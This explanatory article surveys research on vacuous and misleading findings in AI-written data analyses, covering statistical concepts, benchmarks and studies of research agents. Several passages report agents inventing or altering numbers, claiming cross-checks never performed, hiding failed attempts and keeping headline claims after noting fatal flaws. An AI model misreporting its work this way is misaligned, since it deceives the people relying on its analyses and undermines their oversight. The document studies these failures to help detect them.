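# Catching vacuous and misleading findings in AI-written analyses of experimental data

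## What makes a finding vacuous or misleading

An AI-written analysis is an account of experimental data in which a language model wrote the text and often did the calculations too. The data may come from a test of two web pages, for example, or a comparison of several trained AI models. The analysis reports findings, which are statements that the data show something, such as a difference, a trend or a cause. Even when the arithmetic is correct, a finding can be vacuous, meaning that it tells the reader nothing, or misleading, meaning that the evidence for it is much weaker than the wording suggests.

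### From a finished table to a whole study

The simplest AI-written analyses are summaries written after the experiment ends. Optimizely sells software for A/B tests, experiments that show different visitors different versions of a page. Its help page, *Summarize results*, describes a one-click summary that replaces "statistical jargon" with plain-language takeaways. The sample outputs include "Variant B increased conversions by 15%" and "This worked especially well for mobile users". Another vendor, Kameleoon, generates a similar summary whenever a customer opens the relevant tab, and recommends it to people who are "not familiar with statistical methods". In both products, the software computes the results before the model decides what to mention and how to word it.

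Other systems look for the findings themselves. In *InsightChain*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a model a single table and no question. The model writes and runs code to chart the data broadly, picks a pattern, tests it and presents the result in a final chart. *Structured Composition of Verifiable Atomic Insights for Table-to-Report Generation* (2026) describes a more exhaustive approach. Software lists every reasonable combination of a dimension, a metric and a pattern, and a trained model scores how interesting each candidate is. To build the training data, the developers generated about 3,200 candidates from 290 datasets and tasks.

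Agents, at the far end, are language models that act through tools, for instance by writing and running analysis code. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines "AI scientist" systems, which go from hypothesis to finished paper. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 tasks drawn mostly from recent published science. Each agent planned a study, searched the literature, ran the experiments, interpreted them, wrote a report and reviewed its own work, in about 92 steps on average.

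At least one leading laboratory now routinely uses AI agents to analyse experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026, and that its use of agents to analyse experiments and communicate findings had grown since January. In *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis* (2024), Jessica Hullman explained that relying on a model for analysis differs from asking it for help with code because it is closer to letting the model "tell us what to believe".

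### The numbers behind a finding

An invented experiment illustrates the statistical terms. A team starts with one language model, the baseline, and trains ten variants of it, A to J, each with its own training recipe and a single training run. The team then gives every model 200 prompts and measures six rates, including honesty and sycophancy (the share of replies that tell users what they want to hear). Comparing each variant with the baseline on each rate gives 60 comparisons.

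Suppose the baseline is sycophantic on 30% of the prompts and variant C on 21%. The *effect size* is the difference between them, here nine percentage points. Describing the same result as a 30% cut makes it sound larger.

The 200 prompts are a sample of all the prompts the team might have used, and another 200 would have given a slightly different rate. The *standard error* estimates how far a measured rate typically is from the true one because of this sampling. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a rate r measured on n independent questions as the square root of r(1 − r)/n. In a fictional example from the paper, a score of 65.5% on 5,000 questions has a standard error of 0.7 points. With 200 questions it would be about 3.4 points, so making the error five times smaller takes 25 times as many questions. The formula fails when questions come in related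 groups, such as several about one passage. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one the formula gave.

A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of an estimate. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) describes it as the range of effect sizes most compatible with the data, provided the assumptions behind the calculation are correct. If researchers used the method validly many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true effect. In another of Miller's fictional comparisons, one model trails another by 3.1 points, and the interval for the difference runs from −7.2 to +1.0. The data are therefore compatible with either a seven-point deficit or no deficit.

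The *null hypothesis* is usually the assumption that the true effect is zero. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the calculation's other assumptions were true. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is 0.05 or less. As Greenland and colleagues stress, one of the calculation's assumptions is that nobody picked the result for presentation because its p-value was small.

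People very often mistake the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and statistical significance for importance. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians, and found widespread misunderstandings in every group. Even trained readers may therefore fail to correct a summary that reports significance carelessly.

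All these quantities can be computed from the prompts alone, but they then leave out variation between training runs. A *random seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a computation. In a training run, these choices include some of the starting weights and the order of the data. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was wider than every effect of data or recipe they had been interpreting, while the usual error bar for a 1,000-question test was only ±3.4 points.

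Three runs are too few to estimate the spread reliably, and these were fairly small models learning to reason in Greek. But behavioural measures can vary in the same way. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) trained models on the same data with three seeds, and some measured biases were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Even without retraining, a model that samples its replies at random can score differently on two runs of the same test. *evalci* (2026), which presents a statistics library for evaluations, warns that this difference can exceed the reported gap between two models.

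### Four faults

Someone who reads that variant C cut sycophancy by nine points will assume that the result could have come out differently, that nine points is enough to matter, that the team had some reason to report this comparison rather than another, and that a repeat of the experiment would show roughly the same thing. Each of the four faults undermines one of these assumptions.

A *trivial effect* is a real difference too small to matter for the question asked. Greenland and colleagues point out that even very minor effects become statistically significant when a study is large enough. Statistical tests cannot determine what size matters, because that depends on the decision at hand. *Dashboard Remixing* (2026), on software that organises charts and the insights extracted from them, notes that such insights often come without any threshold for practical significance. Experts who tried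 the software found some insights accurate but not very meaningful to people who knew the field, and two of them saw no need for text that stated what was obvious from the chart.

A *tautological finding* is guaranteed by how someone defined the quantities or selected the data. Fei and colleagues describe an agent running on the model GLM-5.2 that studied why small businesses fail to adopt technology. It reported that removing the skills barrier would help most. The ranking came from a simulation whose weights the agent had set by hand, and skills ranked first because its weight was the largest. As a robustness check, the agent varied the weights by up to 40%, which could not show whether the original values were right.

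In a subtler case from the same model, the agent concluded that the combination of three research topics was an "emerging" field. It had decided in advance to drop this conclusion only if, among other things, more than half of all papers combined the three. Its narrow search terms matched about 0.67% of papers, so the conclusion was never at risk of being dropped.

Trivial and tautological findings are the vacuous ones. The other two faults concern findings that would tell the reader something if they held up.

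*Post hoc selection* means choosing which result, metric or subgroup to report after seeing the results. Luo and colleagues compare it to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one yields a small p-value. The table-to-report system does this by design, since it generates thousands of candidates and then keeps the interesting ones. Searching data this way is fine for forming a hypothesis, but it becomes a problem when a report presents the selected result as though nothing else had been examined. Statisticians can correct for the number of comparisons only if they know it. Retraction Watch (2016) reported six principles on p-values from the American Statistical Association, one of which is that "Proper inference requires full reporting and transparency."

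An *unsupported finding* is one that chance could plausibly explain, or that no computation in the analysis backs. A gap of a few points between two models on 200 prompts may well be within chance variation. Fei and colleagues describe a finding with no computation behind it. An agent running on GPT-5 mini wrote that removing half the connections of a small neural network reduced the network's energy use to about 596 picojoules, but its results file listed 1,191.4 picojoules both before and after. The agent had halved the figure while writing the report.

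Optimizely's sample output, "This worked especially well for mobile users", could have several of these faults at once. The finding is selected post hoc if the model looked through devices, regions and age groups before settling on mobile users. It is unsupported if nobody tested whether the effect on mobile users differs from the effect on everyone else. The difference could also be trivial, since the sentence doesn't give its size.

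Another GLM-5.2 agent, comparing sustainability ratings, computed a correlation of exactly −1 between two rating agencies. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to +1. Only two companies had ratings from both agencies, and two points always lie on a straight line, so any two companies with different scores would have given either −1 or +1. The finding is tautological, and two companies are also far too few to support a conclusion about how the agencies' ratings relate.

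### Correct numbers, invented numbers and broken code

A correct number can still mislead readers if the wording around it exaggerates what it means. In the study by Fei and colleagues, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained two systems to detect objects in images and reported a "9.8× improvement". The ratio was correct, but the accuracy score had risen only from 0.015 to 0.15, and a usable detector needs well over 0.5, so neither system worked.

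Another agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5, counted 29 documents that covered three topics together, where about 51 would be expected if the topics were independent. It took this as quantitative confirmation that researchers had studied the topics "in isolation". But narrow topics tend to cluster in separate literatures anyway, so the low count is weak evidence of a missing research programme. It helps to keep the estimates separate from the verdict, which is the conclusion someone draws from them in words. The scoring rules in *InsightChain* make a similar separation for charts, giving only a moderate or low score to a chart that is faithful to the data but uninformative.

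A finding can also rest on invented numbers. In one run, an agent on MiniMax-M3 was pooling results from feeding trials but could not read the tables in one of its sources. It assumed a baseline weight of about 2,800 grams, reconstructed the group averages from that, and reported effect sizes with confidence intervals. Fei and colleagues labeled such cases with a model-based judge that they had checked against human experts. The judge flagged invented results in 3 of 100 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, the lowest rates of any model, and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max.

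Coding errors can also make a finding misleading. When an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash simulated dormant cancer cells, the quantities grew uncontrollably to around 670 billion in arbitrary units, and the agent drew its conclusions from the result. Engineering failures, including numerical blow-ups, crashes and missing files, made up 7.9% of the failures the judge recorded.

Comparing a number with its source shows whether it was invented, and inspecting or rerunning the code can expose a bug. A trivial or tautological finding passes both checks because its number matches the source and comes out the same every time.

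These categories overlap. The halved energy figure is close to an invention, and a bug can turn into an unsupported finding once someone interprets its output. For example, a DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent built a classifier to tell the time of day from gene activity. The classifier gave the same answer for every input and scored exactly at chance. The agent reported a discovery about the kind of biological signal the method relies on, instead of concluding that its code was broken.

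### Four findings from one summary

Now suppose the team with the ten variants gives its results to a language model and asks for a summary. The model reports four findings:

- (a) Variant C cuts sycophancy from 30% to 21%.
- (b) Variant H is the most honest, at 78% against the baseline's 70%.
- (c) Refusal rate and helpfulness score correlate at −0.9.
- (d) In separate logs of 200,000 replies per model, variant F's replies are 1.5 tokens longer than the baseline's, with p about 0.002.

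Finding (a) is persuasive because the effect is large and in the direction the team hoped for, and the word "cuts" suggests that the training recipe caused it. But the finding may lack support. Each rate comes from only 200 prompts, and variant C had one training run, so the recipe's effect can't be separated from the seed's. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model trained repeatedly on the same data with the same settings had harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. This nine-point gap is as large as the one in (a), but it was the most extreme case in the paper, so it shows only that the seed alone can produce a gap of this size. Finding (a) may also reflect post hoc selection, since it is one of 60 comparisons and the summary does not mention the other 59.

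One of the ten variants would usually have scored highest even if all ten recipes were equally good, so calling variant H "the most honest" in (b) may mistake chance for a property of the variant. When scores are noisy, the top scorer has usually had some luck, and its lead tends to overstate how good it is. Post hoc selection is probably the main problem with (b), but the finding may also be unsupported, because it rests on an eight-point difference on 200 prompts and a single training run.

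The correlation of −0.9 in (c) may be a tautology, because the scorer gives every refusal a helpfulness of zero. A model that refuses more will therefore score lower on average even if the replies it does give are just as good. The result is easy to mistake for the discovery of a trade-off between caution and usefulness, since the correlation is very strong and many people already believe in that trade-off. Running more prompts would not help, because the same scoring rule would produce the same pattern.

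Finding (d) may be trivial, although it looks statistically the most solid of the four, with the largest sample and a p-value far below 0.05. The replies average 400 tokens (the words and word fragments in which a model writes), with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 150. The difference of 1.5 tokens is about one word, and it is hard to think of a decision about variant F that one extra word per reply would change. Chance in the sampling of replies probably does not explain the difference, but the p-value does not account for chance variation between training runs, and variant F was trained only once.

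## What models claim when they summarise results or look at noise

The four findings about variants C, H and F come from an invented summary, so they can't show how often real summaries go wrong. Researchers have measured parts of the problem by giving models finished tables, charts or papers, and by asking them about data that contain no pattern. The reported rates range from about 5% of statements to over 70% of summaries, largely because the studies counted different things and tested models of different ages. Nobody appears to have measured all four faults on tables of experimental results.

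### Tables

In *FreshTab*, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025) asked open models to state insights from Wikipedia tables that were too recent (February to May 2025) for the models to have seen in training. Crowdworkers checked 250 statements per model on each of three sets of tables, one of them older, for Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 3 27B and a DeepSeek R1 model. They marked between 24% and 43% of the statements as incorrect or misleading, depending on the model and the set. One model wrote that the film *Bird* had won the most awards at a festival. This finding is tautological because the table listed only *Bird*'s awards.

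The models made fewer errors on the new tables than on comparable older ones, partly because they wrote simpler statements, such as "France is in qualifying group D." Gemma wrote the most statements of this kind and got higher scores from an automated judge. A model can therefore do well on a test that counts only errors by saying little. The crowdworkers could also mark a statement as "boring", meaning obvious from a glance at the table. This label is close to a direct measure of triviality, but Onderková and colleagues published the error counts without the share of boring statements.

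*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) gave models a real results table from a comparison of gene activity under two conditions. For each gene, the table already listed the false discovery rate (the expected share of reported effects that are not real) at which the gene would count as a finding, so the models only had to pick out the right rows. With a limit of 5%, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 returned exactly the right genes. When they were asked for the borderline genes, between 5% and 10%, their overlap with the correct list fell to 0.47 for GPT-5.2 and 0.28 for Gemini 3, measured as the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Riasat attributes this to the models selecting too many genes. Their answers barely changed over ten runs, so repeating the question would not have exposed the problem.

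Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero at both thresholds, and in another task it named 20 genes per run that were not in the table. It failed even the simple filter, so it may not have read the table properly, which is a different problem from judging evidence badly. These figures all come from a single dataset, so none of them is a general error rate.

Models can also infer an effect from data that show none. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) presented three models with medical scenarios in which, for example, 40% of patients who took a pill recovered and so did 40% of those who did not. All three systematically concluded that the treatment caused recovery.

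### Charts

The best models of early 2026 made few factual errors when describing charts. *ChartFI* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) had seven models describe 896 complex charts from research papers and used a judge model to check the descriptions. The judge marked as wrong about 5% of statements from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, 13% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 27% from Llama 4 Scout. In a small test against human labels, the checking method caught 88% of errors. Misreading the highest or lowest value is a common error. In 100 captions from older models, *ChartCap* (2025) put wrong maxima or minima at 20%, more than any other error type.

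Accurate descriptions were often superficial. Wang and colleagues found that the models strongly tended to describe how a chart was drawn, such as its axes and colours. On a five-point scale, no model scored above 3.32 for picking out the most important insights, or above 2.54 for explaining causes and separating evidence from speculation. The prompt required at least 150 words, which may have encouraged padding.

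In a second chart study, *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?*, Eliza and Rahman (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout to describe 102 charts and label each claim as direct, derived or speculative. The models labelled 73.9% of their claims in a "Real-World Significance" section as speculative, compared with 13.8% in a "Contextual Insights" section. The prompt required both sections, so these figures don't measure how often models speculate unasked, but they do suggest that a "why it matters" box in a dashboard will contain mostly speculation. Giving the models extra material, such as data tables and captions, clearly reduced the speculative share only for GPT-5.4, by about six percentage points.

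Eliza and Rahman also checked 4,210 numbers from the claims labelled direct and found that 77.5% matched a value in the chart's data. The rest are not all mistakes, because a correctly calculated difference between two values might not match any value in the data, and in half of the conditions the models saw only an image.

All three models gave higher ratings for how much evidence they had when they were told that supporting data existed but were not shown it. GPT-5.4's average rating rose from 1.83 to 2.86 out of 5.

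### Summaries of scientific papers

The largest study of overclaiming in summaries, *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025, *Royal Society Open Science*), covers prose and uses models that are now outdated. It compared 4,900 summaries by ten models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the original texts. The coders looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: dropping the limits on whom it covers, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a result into a recommendation. One of the original texts reported a trial in which two specific weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

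Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table gives the share of summaries with a broad conclusion for the four newer models that were given both a plain request and one telling them not to introduce inaccuracies. These models were tested in March 2025.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
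| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude. Across the whole study, it raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it. Setting the models to their least random output lowered the odds by 76% compared with a typical setting.

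Human experts did better than the models. Peters and Chin-Yee compared how GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised 100 full medical articles with the summaries that specialists wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries.

These rates measure how often models broadened a claim, and a broader claim isn't necessarily false. Many readers would accept a change from "was associated" to "is associated", but it counted as an overgeneralisation. The coders did not assess whether the evidence justified the wider claim. Still, someone who asks for a summary would not expect the model to extend the conclusions.

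Newer models may well do better. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75 questions about cancer research papers without inventing or distorting anything. Even if the answers were independent, zero errors in 75 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%. Answering a specific question also leaves less room for broadening a claim than writing a summary, so this result doesn't replace the 2025 figures.

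### Patterns in noise

In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when there is no pattern to find. The title is Francis Bacon's term for the human habit of seeing more order than exists. They showed five models the first five numbers of 724 series and asked them to describe the regularity in one sentence. Some series followed a simple rule, some followed one except for a single number that was off by one, and 100 were random. The models were GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, mostly in versions from April 2025.

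On average, the models called a random series random only 12.8% of the time, from never for Llama 3.3 to 28% for o3. Occasionally they found a rule that fit the five numbers. In the other 73% of cases, they gave a rule that did not fit the numbers, as judged by o3. Explanations from o3 and o4-mini were especially inventive, involving atomic numbers, tarot cards and telephone country codes.

o3 had proposed a rule for 72 of the random series, and it later rejected 48 of those rules when it assessed them. It could apparently recognise many of its false patterns, even though it had stated them earlier.

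Ishikawa and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt allowing the model to answer "random" if it found no significant regularity. On average, the models now correctly called 75.8% of the random series random, up sharply from before, and wrong answers fell from 73% to 22%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception, with its share of correct answers rising only from 17% to 30%. Much of the original failure therefore came from a prompt that assumed there was a pattern.

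Permission helped less with the series that had one number out of place. Even with the new prompt, the models described only 45% to 54% of these correctly on average, depending on the type of series, compared with 78% of the random ones. This is worrying for anyone summarising experiments, since noisy results often look almost regular. But five bare numbers are very different from a results table, and the study doesn't show how often a model would invent a trend in one.

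Kucharski's demonstration in *The era of the statisticAIn?* is closer to real analysis, although it doesn't measure how often models report patterns in noise. Kucharski simulated 100 people with five demographic characteristics and six behaviours, all random noise. He gave the dataset to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. Claude reported that more educated people had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019) and suggested that flexible schedules might explain a slight upturn among postgraduates.

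Claude withdrew the finding after Kucharski pointed out that it had made many comparisons. It had run about 25 tests, and multiplying the p-value by 25 gave 0.475, which is far from significant. It also admitted choosing the two most extreme education groups for a follow-up test after seeing the results.

A fresh session with the same data produced a different set of findings, none of them real. Claude reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men, and that the relationship between screen time and exercise depended on age and occupation. It added a "Why it matters" note to each finding, with implications for public health messaging and leisure services.

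The finding about women had a p-value of 0.0001, which would remain significant after the same correction for 25 tests. In the first session, Claude had described its education result as the strongest in the data after comparing all the groups, so it had apparently overlooked a stronger one. Neither report gave an accurate picture of what Claude had tried. Kucharski doesn't name the model behind Claude Code, and two sessions with one dataset show only that this can happen.

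### What insight benchmarks score

Benchmarks for automated insight tools could supply the missing rates, but most only measure whether a tool finds the insights the benchmark's designers expected. InsightBench, one of the most widely used, has 100 datasets with lists of reference insights. As *DataSTORM* (2026) explains, a judge model gives each reference insight the score of its closest match among everything the tool produced. Adding unsupported findings therefore doesn't lower a tool's score. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) uses the same method for its insight task.

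*InsightEval* (2025) also reports precision, which usually means the share of a tool's insights that match the reference list. Precision penalises extra findings, but a true finding that isn't on the list lowers the score as much as an invented one.

A correct insight can still rest on poor evidence. In *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet explored the databases itself, and about 4% of its sampled insights were correct but based on limited or wrong observations.

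Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis*, drew 2,398 questions and answers from published articles and kept the 1,420 whose answers they could reproduce with code. That makes sense for a test of correct answers, but it removes the unsupported claims that a model ought to reject.

Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos (2026), in *Open Tabular Insight Extraction*, reviewed 160 works on getting insights from tables and concluded that benchmarks mostly do not measure how well an answer serves the person who asked. Their example is an official who wants average air pollution by borough to plan traffic policy. Even a correctly computed average may mislead, because it reflects where the sensors are rather than where people breathe the air. According to *InsightChain*, some common image-based scores can rate a chart with misleading axes above an honest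 one.

Some tools include a partial safeguard. The system in *Structured Composition of Verifiable Atomic Insights for Table-to-Report Generation* backs every claim in its reports with a database query. This should catch a number that no computation supports, but not a trivial or tautological finding.

### The missing experiment

To measure all four faults, researchers would need tables for which they know the truth. They could simulate experiments like the ten-variant one, making some tables with no real effects, some with only effects smaller than a minimum set in advance for what matters, and others with effects worth acting on. Some tables should also include two metrics that the scoring rule ties together, like refusals and helpfulness in finding (c).

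Each model would get the finished table twice, once with a neutral request for a summary and once with a note that "no notable differences" is an acceptable answer. The newest models in the chart studies above were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the experiment should include their successors. People should summarise some of the same tables, to show whether the models do worse than human analysts.

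Raters would then split each summary into separate claims without knowing who wrote it or what kind of table it describes. For each claim, they would record the comparison, the direction and size of the effect, how certain the wording sounds and whether it asserts a cause. Checking these records against the simulation would identify most unsupported, trivial and tautological findings. Post hoc selection is harder to label because each selected claim may be accurate on its own, so raters would also have to note whether the summary says how many comparisons the table contained and why these were chosen.

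The main result would be the share of no-effect tables for which a model claims an effect. The researchers would also have to count the important effects each model leaves out, because otherwise a model that reported nothing would have a perfect score. With 400 no-effect tables and a true rate of 10%, the standard error would be 1.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would be about plus or minus three points. This calculation should count tables rather than claims, since several claims about one table are likely to be wrong together.

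## How often agents overclaim when they run the whole analysis

A model that summarises a finished table can misread it or describe it badly. An agent that runs the whole analysis can also make mistakes earlier, when it chooses the data, the measure and the test. In the largest study of such runs, 78% contained at least one instance of overclaiming. Studies that count individual statements or tests instead of runs report quite different figures.

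### Eight hundred research runs

AutoResearchEval, an August 2026 benchmark by Fei and colleagues, has 100 tasks drawn from a pool of 5,878 papers. In 70 of the tasks, the agent was told what the field already believed and which question was open, but not what the paper had found. The other 30 tasks set a measurable target, such as a published score to beat.

Eight systems each attempted every task once, for a total of 800 runs. A system here is a model plus a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and keeps it working. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran in Claude Code. GPT-5 mini ran in OpenAI's Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash ran in Google's Gemini CLI.

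Experts read complete runs, wrote down the faults they saw and sorted them into 45 failure patterns. A judge model then checked all 800 runs and found about 16 different patterns in an average run.

In 78.1% of runs, the agent exaggerated its findings and concealed negative results or failed attempts. This overlaps with post hoc selection, since readers see only the attempts that worked. In 77.5% of runs, the agent drew a conclusion that its method did not support.

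*Circular validation* occurred in 69.0% of runs. This means the agent tested a claim against something that could only confirm it, such as data generated from its own assumptions. One GLM-5.2 agent was supposed to learn the behaviour of a simulated system from noisy observations. It instead entered the equations that had produced the data and got a prediction error of exactly zero. A DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent adjusted its model until it reproduced four published decomposition temperatures, then presented the close match as the discovery of a physical mechanism. An automated grader gave that conclusion 0.9 out of 1 for agreement with the original paper.

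In 52.4% of runs, the agent reported a side effect of its own pipeline as a finding, like the broken time-of-day classifier described earlier. A MiniMax-M3 agent made a related mistake when a tenfold unit error led it to conclude that one form of battery ageing was "essentially undetectable" from voltage readings, which contradicted the paper behind the task. Statistical misuse, such as drawing conclusions without any test or measure of uncertainty, appeared in 51.9% of runs. None of the 45 patterns specifically covers trivial effects, so the frequency of those effects is unknown.

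In the most common pattern, found in 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw and then left it uncorrected. For example, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 compared a simulated chemical effect with a control that was exactly zero. The agent noted in its review that the control had to be zero because of how the simulation sampled its cases, but it kept the comparison in its conclusion and called the effect "robust".

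Another agent reported that a simple model had beaten a baseline neural network by 22.4% at forecasting a building's heating and cooling load, but the network had barely learned anything. In its review, the agent called the baseline "almost certainly broken" and the headline result "uninterpretable", yet the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure.

The prompt may explain part of the 82.5%. It told agents to append a review naming the weakest point in their argument, but it did not tell them to revise the report afterwards. However, it also told them to hedge the conclusion honestly if the evidence was weak, so an agent that kept an unqualified headline despite weak evidence was not following its instructions.

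### The judge behind the percentages

The judge was Claude Opus 5, working as an agent. It received the run record (the code, logs, data files and intermediate results from an analysis) and could rerun calculations. It had to cite evidence for every fault, such as a line in a log or an exact value. A second pass matched each fault to one of the 45 patterns.

The run record matters because a report can describe work that never happened. A DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent wrote that it had cross-checked its coding of two historical texts against a catalogue of 44 items. Its code contained no such catalogue, but an automated grader that never compared the report with the code gave the run full marks.

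Three experts labelled 50 of the runs to check the judge. Fei and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The judge's kappa with the experts was 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a single call to the same model with only the transcript. The experts' kappa with one another was 0.85 after five rounds of sharpening the definitions. The experts had also marked about 85% of the patterns the judge flagged, and the judge missed about 19% of the patterns the experts marked.

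Fei and colleagues do not give the agreement for each pattern, so the error in the 78.1% and the other shares is unknown. The instructions to the judge may also have raised the shares by encouraging it to count borderline cases. They asked for 25 to 40 faults per run, though they allowed fewer for runs with one fatal problem. An automatic check normally rejected an analysis with fewer than 28 faults, and the next attempt had to list at least five more.

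A long report also has more chances to include an overclaim. If a report made 20 claims and each independently had a 7% chance of being an overclaim, about 77% of reports would contain at least one. The 78.1% could therefore come from agents that overstate only a small share of their claims or from agents that overstate most of them.

### Hypothesis tests with known answers

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) needs no judge because it uses questions with known answers. Its benchmark, P-Bench, has 425 hypothesis tests from economics, biology and medicine. Each task gives the agent a research question and a real dataset. The agent has to choose a statistical test, run it, report the p-value and decide whether the result is significant at 0.05. The answer key comes from running a reference version of the original analysis, and experts audited every task.

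The 222 hard tasks need careful modelling or contain a problem the researchers planted in the data, such as missing or extreme values. The other 203 are easy. One score requires only the right decision about significance, and a stricter one also requires a p-value close to the reference. If the reference is 0.01, for example, a p-value from about 0.002 to 0.038 is close enough. The table gives averages over three attempts at each task.

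| Model | Easy, right decision | Easy, p-value also close | Hard, right decision | Hard, p-value also close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8% | 46.1% | 58.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.4% | 36.3% | 37.5% | 13.2% |
| Fisher-R1-7B | 87.0% | 65.7% | 63.4% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
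| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

On the hard tasks, GPT-5.4 scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. Scores can fall below 50% because the scoring software marked an answer wrong if it could not read it. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that more than one test may be defensible for the same question, so the low scores for p-values do not all reflect mistakes either.

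In one task, GPT-5.4 had to test whether tumours with more mutations also differ in purity, the share of a sample that is cancer cells. A few extreme data points made the two quantities look strongly related. GPT-5.4 noticed these outliers but still fitted a straight line, which such points can shift substantially, and reported a highly significant association. A rank-based test, which uses only the order of the values and so limits the influence of outliers, found no significant association. Like the agents that diagnosed their own flaws in AutoResearchEval, GPT-5.4 recognised the warning signs but did not change its analysis.

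Miao and colleagues tried to train this weakness away with Fisher-R1. They took two small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 14B, and wrote simulated tasks for which software could compute the correct p-value. They first trained the models on 3,851 analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that had passed automatic checks. They then trained them on simulated tasks with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Most of the reward depended on how close the model's p-value was to the correct one.

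After training, the smaller model made the right decision on 63.4% of hard tasks, up from 37.5%. Much of the improvement came from completing more tasks. In one pass over all 425 tasks, operational failures fell from 43.5% to 8.5%, while wrong method choices fell from 11.8% to 6.8%. On tasks with planted data problems, the trained model still got both the decision and the p-value right only 23.1% of the time, up from 12.1%.

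Miao and colleagues also say that the larger Fisher-R1 outperforms GPT-5.4. Its lead on the stricter score for hard tasks is 2.5 points, but with 222 tasks, each score has a standard error of about three points. GPT-5.4 makes more correct decisions on the easy tasks.

P-Bench measures one kind of unsupported finding well. Each of its tasks has a single hypothesis fixed in advance, so the benchmark does not test whether an agent corrects for multiple comparisons or notices that a statistically significant effect is too small to matter.

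### Correct numbers and wrong conclusions

Agents usually copy their results into the text correctly, at least when the analysis is well defined. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 between February and July 2026. The agent analyzed data from a published study of eye disease, with the study's original code as the reference. In nearly all of the 17 runs that completed the analysis, the numbers in the text matched the logs.

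A clinician rated 8 of the 17 narrative summaries fully satisfactory and found minor issues in another 7. The remaining two had clinically meaningful errors. In one, the agent reported that a drug improved an outcome on which the original study had found no effect. In the other, it reported that patients with better initial vision kept good vision for a shorter time. A bug in the code had reversed this result, but the agent described the result as a paradox instead of looking for the bug.

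The two best analysis plans led to some of the worst results. One script crashed, and the other included a variable that its plan had explicitly excluded. Six runs left out the same 184 cases because they made the same mistake with a cut-off value, so comparing repeated runs would not have exposed it. The study covers one agent and one dataset, which the original researchers had already cleaned.

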